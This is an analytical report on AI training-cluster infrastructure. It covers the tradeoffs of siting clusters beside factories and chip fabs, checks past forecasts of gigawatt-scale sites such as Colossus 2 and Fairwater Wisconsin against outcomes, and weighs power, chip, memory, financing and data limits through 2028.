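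Chip making is the hardest part of having robots copy their own industry. Terafab's schedule allows about two years between the start of construction in Grimes County and volume production, even though Musk's companies are in a hurry. The most advanced chip-printing machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, which makes a few dozen a year. Robots working around the clock could put up the building much faster, but they would still have to wait for the machines or learn to make them. For the industry to copy itself every year, the supply of everything it needs, including these machines, would have to double every year.

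### What a shared site costs

Data is cheap to send over long distances and training can tolerate delay, which weakens most of the arguments for putting training compute beside other industry. Sharing a site also isn't free.

A computing cluster and a factory on the same site compete for power. Tesla plans 400 MW of computing on a campus with a car plant, a battery line and a robot factory that is still under construction. If the local grid's supply is limited, power used by the chips is unavailable to the rest of the campus. In Grimes County, the plan is to generate power from natural gas, according to Jalopnik, and residents objected to this at a public hearing in June.

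Chip plants also need very steady power. A dip that lasts a fraction of a second can ruin wafers that have spent weeks in production. In February 2021 a winter storm forced Austin's utility to cut power to Samsung's chip plant there, which lost about 71,000 wafers and took more than a month to recover. A training cluster's power use can swing by tens of megawatts every second or two, so it is poorly suited to a site beside such a plant unless batteries or separate power lines isolate the two.

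Sharing a site also means that one storm, fire, grid fault or court order can stop the factory and the cluster on the same day. Jamnagar, for example, lies on a coast that gets cyclones. Two sites 500 km apart would rarely lose power at the same time.

The strongest reason to put training compute beside other industry is speed. A factory with 50 MW to spare today could run about 34,000 H100s, which would earn about $700 million a year at $2.40 per GPU-hour. If the alternative is to wait a year or more for a new grid connection, a shared site is the right choice, whatever its other faults. But very few factories have several hundred megawatts to spare, so this argument supports using a shared site for the first stage of a cluster but helps little in deciding where to put the next gigawatt.

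Although a cluster competes with a neighboring factory for power, it can also protect the factory from shortages if its owner is willing to interrupt training runs. Pausing a cluster for the few hours a year when power runs short costs far less than cutting off a chip plant even once. The two only need to be on the same part of the grid, though a single owner could arrange this more easily.

The risk of sharing a site seems fairly manageable if the cluster is used only for training. A developer can store copies of a half-trained model elsewhere and continue after an outage, and a factory that uses finished models can keep working while the cluster is down. Losing the buildings and chips would still be very expensive, and an insurer would probably notice that they were all in one place.

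| Reason | Example | Does it need closeness? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared power station or spare grid connection | SK and Amazon in Ulsan | Yes, but only while there is spare power |
| Shared energy business | Reliance at Jamnagar | No, the solar power comes from Kutch |
| Simulation, robot training and chip design | Samsung, SK and Hyundai | No, except for a few racks that control machines |
| Making servers and cooling equipment | SoftBank at Lordstown | Only for testing new designs |
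| Making chips | Terafab | Partly, for development; not for the training cluster |
| Heat from the chips | Meta in Odense | Yes, but the heat is worth little |
| Steam from on-site turbines | Refineries and paper mills | Yes |
| Jobs and tax terms | Terafab's deals in Texas | Only if a government requires it |
| Robot factories that build more compute | *The Industrial Explosion* and *AI 2027* | Probably not, since robots and chips can travel |

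## How large will clusters become, and how have earlier forecasts done?

In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five American sites to reach 1 GW between January and July 2026. Three of them have probably done so, each two to four months late. A fourth will probably get there in 2027, and the fifth has stopped growing at well under 1 GW.

The forecast used facility power, which includes cooling, while Epoch AI's late-2026 ranking uses IT power. Only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle exceed 1 GW of IT power, so comparing the two lists directly would wrongly count Abilene as a miss. The table converts IT power to facility power with Epoch AI's standard peak PUEs (ratios of facility power to IT power) of 1.2 and 1.4. Abilene's own ratio is about 1.43, since each building has 103 MW of IT power and an estimated 147 MW of facility power.

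| Site | 1 GW forecast for | IT power now (MW) | Facility power now (MW) | Passed 1 GW | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 | 1,240 | March 2026 | 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 | 1,500–1,740 | April–June 2026 | 2–4 months late |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | 636 | 760–890 | no | fell short |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 | 810–950 | January–July 2027 (projected) | 8–14 months late |
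| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 824 | 1,180 | November 2026 | 4 months late |

New Carlisle had about 750 MW with cooling at the end of 2025, and five more buildings brought it to about 1,090 MW in March. Abilene had only about 880 MW with six buildings, so its result depends on the uncertain November date for the last two buildings.

The forecast listed Fairwater Atlanta as "Microsoft Fayetteville", after the town. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the start of the site's third and fourth buildings to June 2026 and projects no further growth. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but it isn't clear whether Microsoft will use them.

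Prometheus is the clearest case of chips waiting for power. Meta put many of the chips in weatherproof tents, which are quick to build. At the end of August, twelve tents in the north of the site looked finished but had no connection to a working power plant, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. Six of them may not be connected until mid-2028. The November 2025 forecast also counted some buildings that turned out not to be for AI.

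Epoch AI has forecast size more accurately than dates. It expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, and in November the site reached 1.475 million. It has already lowered its forecasts for two later sites, from about 5 million H100e each to 4.1 million at Hyperion and 4.5 million at Fairwater Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) forecast 3.3 GW in Wisconsin by late 2027. After Microsoft's redesign, the forecast is about 2.7 GW, including cooling, in May 2028.

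Most of the actual dates in the table are also Epoch AI's estimates, so it was largely checking its forecasts against its own figures. It expects 80% of its dates for the largest sites to be accurate to within three months, so the delay at New Carlisle could be a measurement error. But all five errors are in the same direction, which suggests that the forecasts were too optimistic.

### Forecasts for the rest of the decade

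The longer forecasts mostly extend a trend. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series with a chapter on the "trillion-dollar cluster". He noted that the compute of the largest training runs was growing about tenfold every two years and extended the line:

| Year | H100e | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | billions of dollars |
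| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | over a trillion |

He expected fast-growing AI revenue to pay for this and American natural gas to power it. His forecast for 2026 looks very good. Colossus 2 slightly exceeds it on both H100e and power, and would cost about $47 billion at Epoch AI's usual price per gigawatt. However, he was describing single training clusters, and three companies share Colossus 2. His forecast for 2028 looks much too high, since the largest site due by the middle of that year has less than half the computing capacity and about a quarter of the power he forecast.

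Two months later Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* They estimated how large a training run power, chip production, training data and communication delays between chips would each allow, instead of extrapolating the trend, and found power and chips to be the tightest limits. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030, and expected single campuses of 1 to 5 GW by then. Fairwater Wisconsin would be in the middle of that range two years early.

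It is harder to judge whether a training run will reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Training compute would have to grow roughly threefold a year from the forum estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest 2026 models, which is slower than the long-run fivefold rate. But even a run of 8.6 months, about the longest that makes economic sense, would need 13 million H100e at 35% utilisation, almost three times what Fairwater Wisconsin should have.

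Pilz and colleagues published the most detailed projection in 2025. They started from Colossus 1, which had 200,000 chips, and applied the growth rates of leading systems since 2019. This gave 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 GW of power for June 2030. They also gave figures for the years in between, so the first one can be checked.

| | Projected for June 2026 | Projected for June 2027 | Colossus 2 in June 2026 |
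|---|---|---|---|
| H100e (16-bit) | 500,000 | 1 million | 1.1 million |
| Chips | 300,000 | 500,000 | 440,000 |
| Power | 600 MW | 1 GW | 946 MW (IT) |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | $25 billion | about $25 billion |

The largest site was about a year ahead of the projection on every measure. Pilz and colleagues had warned that using growth rates for company systems alone would give higher projections. But the lead may not last. They projected 3 million H100e and 2 GW for June 2028, and current plans for that date total about 2.5 million H100e in 16-bit arithmetic and 2.3 GW of IT power.

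Romeo Dean's April 2025 compute forecast for *AI 2027* covers whole companies and the world's total stock of chips. Dean expected the world's AI computing to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, which implies about 22 million in March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold through 2025, which would have been running by then, total 20.2 million H100e, close to Dean's forecast.

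Dean also expected the leading developer to have 15 to 20 million H100e by December 2027. OpenAI had about 1.7 million in December 2025, and its total would have to roughly triple each year to reach that range. Its spending on compute is growing about that fast. No single site will be anywhere near that size, so the developer would have to spread its chips over many campuses.

Forecasts for individual sites have been too early, and some trend forecasts have been too low. One explanation is that a site forecast is wrong whenever that site is late, but the record cluster size can keep rising as long as one of several large sites is roughly on time.

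### What companies plan to have by 2028

Epoch AI now expects the following sites to be among the largest. The last two columns show what each could do in a 90-day training run at 35% utilisation.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Expected | IT power (MW) | H100e | FLOP, 8-bit | FLOP, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | operating | 1,246 | 1.5 million | 7.9 × 10²⁷ | 4.0 × 10²⁷ |
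| Goodnight, Texas | Google | October 2027 | 1,006 | 2.0 million | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | possibly Meta | November 2027 | 1,133 | 2.3 million | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | January 2028 | 1,632 | 4.1 million | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | May 2028 | 2,263 | 4.5 million | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁷ |

The gap between the last two columns is large because most of the new capacity should come from NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which are much faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic. For Goodnight, Hyperion and Fairwater, the share of Rubin chips is a guess based on Epoch AI's projections of computing per megawatt. Goodnight and Cedar Rapids would be slightly worse than Colossus 2 is today for a training run in 16-bit arithmetic.

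Even in terms of 8-bit performance, growth is due to slow. The step from Colossus 2 today to Fairwater Wisconsin in May 2028 would be growth of about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold a year since 2024. Power would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold. Epoch AI's trend line passes 8 million H100e in May 2028, nearly twice what Fairwater is expected to have.

In June 2026 Epoch AI expected a plateau until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend when Cedar Rapids and Hyperion opened. On 30 October it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 to 2.3 million H100e, according to its *AI data centers updates*, because it had replaced some of the projected Rubin chips with an older model. Its figure for the site's power did not change. Nobody outside the project knows which chips the site will use, so the H100e column is much less certain than the power column.

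The dates may slip too. In Epoch AI's June data, Cedar Rapids was due to start in mid-November 2026 with almost a million H100e. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* reports that no building was running in late October, and now gives a forecast of half a million H100e by New Year. Goodnight was due to start in June, according to the same data, but Epoch AI's *Goodnight* still listed no operating chips in late July.

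An unlisted site could still beat the listed ones if its owner builds as fast as xAI did at Colossus 2. Epoch AI reviewed the known candidates and concluded that the record was unlikely to grow faster than the trend through 2028.

The planned Fairwater Wisconsin site could do about 50 times Grok 4's training compute in 90 days, or about 140 times (7 × 10²⁸ FLOP) in 8.6 months. In November 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated that the largest training run in November 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents. No single site is due to have that many by then, so a developer who wanted to stay on that trend would have to split the run across sites, make it longer, or wait a few months for Hyperion.

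Outsiders might not know about such a run. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. Colossus 2 could do that in 11 days in 8-bit arithmetic, or 23 days in 16-bit. But the question resolves on statements by developers or estimates by Epoch AI, and both have become rare for the largest models. It could therefore resolve "no" even if several companies had passed the threshold.

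### Power and chips

Power is probably the tightest limit on single sites until 2028. Prometheus has finished tents that have no electricity. In April 2026, Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* quoted the head of a cloud company saying that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for". At Cedar Rapids, a shell company owned by the developer QTS has asked for 616 MW, which fits the first phase but is less than half of what the full site needs. According to Cleanview, Google is getting around the limit at Goodnight by running two buildings entirely on their own gas turbines and connecting four others to the grid.

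Other sites seem to be waiting for something besides power. At Abilene, the substation looked complete in July 2026, but four buildings were still being fitted out. At Hyperion, the power equipment for a load of 1.8 GW was due to be in service by this December, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* forecasts no running chips until January 2028. Three gas turbines with a combined 2.3 GW are due at about the same time as the chips. Epoch AI assumes they are only for backup, but if Meta needs them to run the site, power is the limit there too.

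Chip supply is a weaker limit on the size of any one site. Pilz and colleagues estimated that a leading cluster of 2 million chips in 2030 would need 1% to 27% of that year's production. Even the top of that range is feasible. The nine later buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin would need around 410,000 Rubin GPUs, compared with the 2 to 4.5 million AI chips a year that Pilz and colleagues used as their 2024 baseline.

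Chips matter more for the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than world chip production by taking a larger share of it. Together they had about 2.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or a seventh of all the chips sold. If they keep growing 3.5-fold a year while the total grows 2.25-fold, they will have half of the total by late 2028. After that, they would have less room to increase their share, so their growth would depend mostly on how fast chip factories expand, and capital spending on AI is already near $1 trillion a year.

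The supply of memory could tighten this limit. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 80 for an H100, and three companies make nearly all memory of this kind. The 410,000 GPUs for Wisconsin would need as much of it as 1.5 million H100s. A memory shortage already holds back Huawei, but there is no sign yet that one has delayed a particular American site.

### Money

Fairwater Wisconsin should cost about $86 billion and Hyperion $62 billion. The leading cluster that Pilz and colleagues project for 2030 would cost $200 billion for hardware and another $90 billion for buildings and power equipment. No AI developer could pay for that from its current profits.

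Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's experience that financing is unlikely to limit AI compute soon. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American computing, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly that amount in loans, much of it before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly.

Investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs in about 16 stages and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the company's loans. If Anthropic stops paying, investors can sell the racks, and the chip company Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, covers shortfalls on $30 billion of the debt. The interest rate is 5.75% on most of that $30 billion and 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom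 doesn't back and which is repaid last.

The data centres have a similar arrangement. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of IT capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings on Anthropic's behalf, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack doesn't pay.

This is good evidence that lenders will fund a developer with a short record if a richer company shares the risk, but weaker evidence that they will do so for much larger sums. Broadcom and the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 GW this way through 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would be almost $700 billion, and if Broadcom backed the same share, it would be promising to cover around $600 billion. Lenders would have good reason to doubt such a promise, and would have to accept far more unsupported debt at higher rates or find other guarantors. The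 case study also provides little evidence about giant sites, since the five data centres average under 300 MW.

Some people in the industry think money is already the main limit. The Information made that argument when it introduced a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. It cited Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of demand by 2030, which would cost about $7 trillion. Smaller cloud companies have less cash than Google or Microsoft, so they may well run short first. The largest companies are also spending heavily relative to their cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can borrow the difference for years, but not if spending keeps growing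 at its current rate.

### Local refusal and the returns to larger runs

Local opposition has mostly moved or delayed projects, and there is little evidence that it has limited the size of the largest sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* mentions a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, and opposition to a site in Michigan, but concludes that all seven American Stargate sites still had time to finish by 2029. A withdrawal doesn't always free the land. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the project's user, with 1.5 million H100e due in late 2027. Local refusal could matter more for campuses of 5 GW or more, because few other places could host one. The vote on SpaceX's 6 GW project in Arizona is an early test.

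A company might also decide that a larger run isn't worthwhile, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Text could also become scarce. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, a 90-day run on all of Fairwater Wisconsin would use about 280 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as Llama 3.1 did. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text written by people. Developers can add video, images and model-written text, but nobody has shown publicly how well this works at that scale.

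Poor returns from larger pre-training runs wouldn't necessarily reduce the demand for chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and it needs computing power to serve its customers. But inference and reinforcement learning can both run at medium-sized sites, so companies would have much less reason to build one 5 GW campus instead of ten 500 MW campuses.
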